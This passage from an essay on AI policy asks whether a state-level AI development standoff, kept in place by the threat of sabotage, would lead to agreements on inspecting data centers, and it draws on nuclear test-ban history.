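A standoff could also fail to produce an agreement because its success reduces the pressure for one. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that states won't rush to build verification without a strong reason, and expect the fear of sabotage to provide one. If months pass without an attack or a breakout, that fear will probably fade, and officials will find it harder to justify letting foreign inspectors into their data centers.

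The nuclear cases give this worry some support. Nobody added inspections to the promises of 1991. During almost three years without tests, the negotiators in Geneva didn't settle how many inspections to allow. The pause in testing didn't bring them closer to agreement, though they might have failed under more pressure too, since Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies.

An AI standoff would be less comfortable in one respect, because companies would lose the money they expected to earn from better models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this pressure to help, because they think states will accept inspections in order to develop AI further without being attacked. But companies will also lobby to end the standoff, and governments may find that easier than arranging inspections if the equipment is still two years away.

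Meanwhile, the danger can grow without visible signs. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating doubles over the first 24 months, even though a president would probably see those two years as a success.

Rivals could set an expiry date for a pause and renew the pause only if work on verification was on schedule. Eisenhower's one-year promise had an expiry date, but after that date the halt continued for another twenty months, though nobody was bound by it. A deadline would put pressure on negotiators only if they believed both governments were willing to let the pause end.
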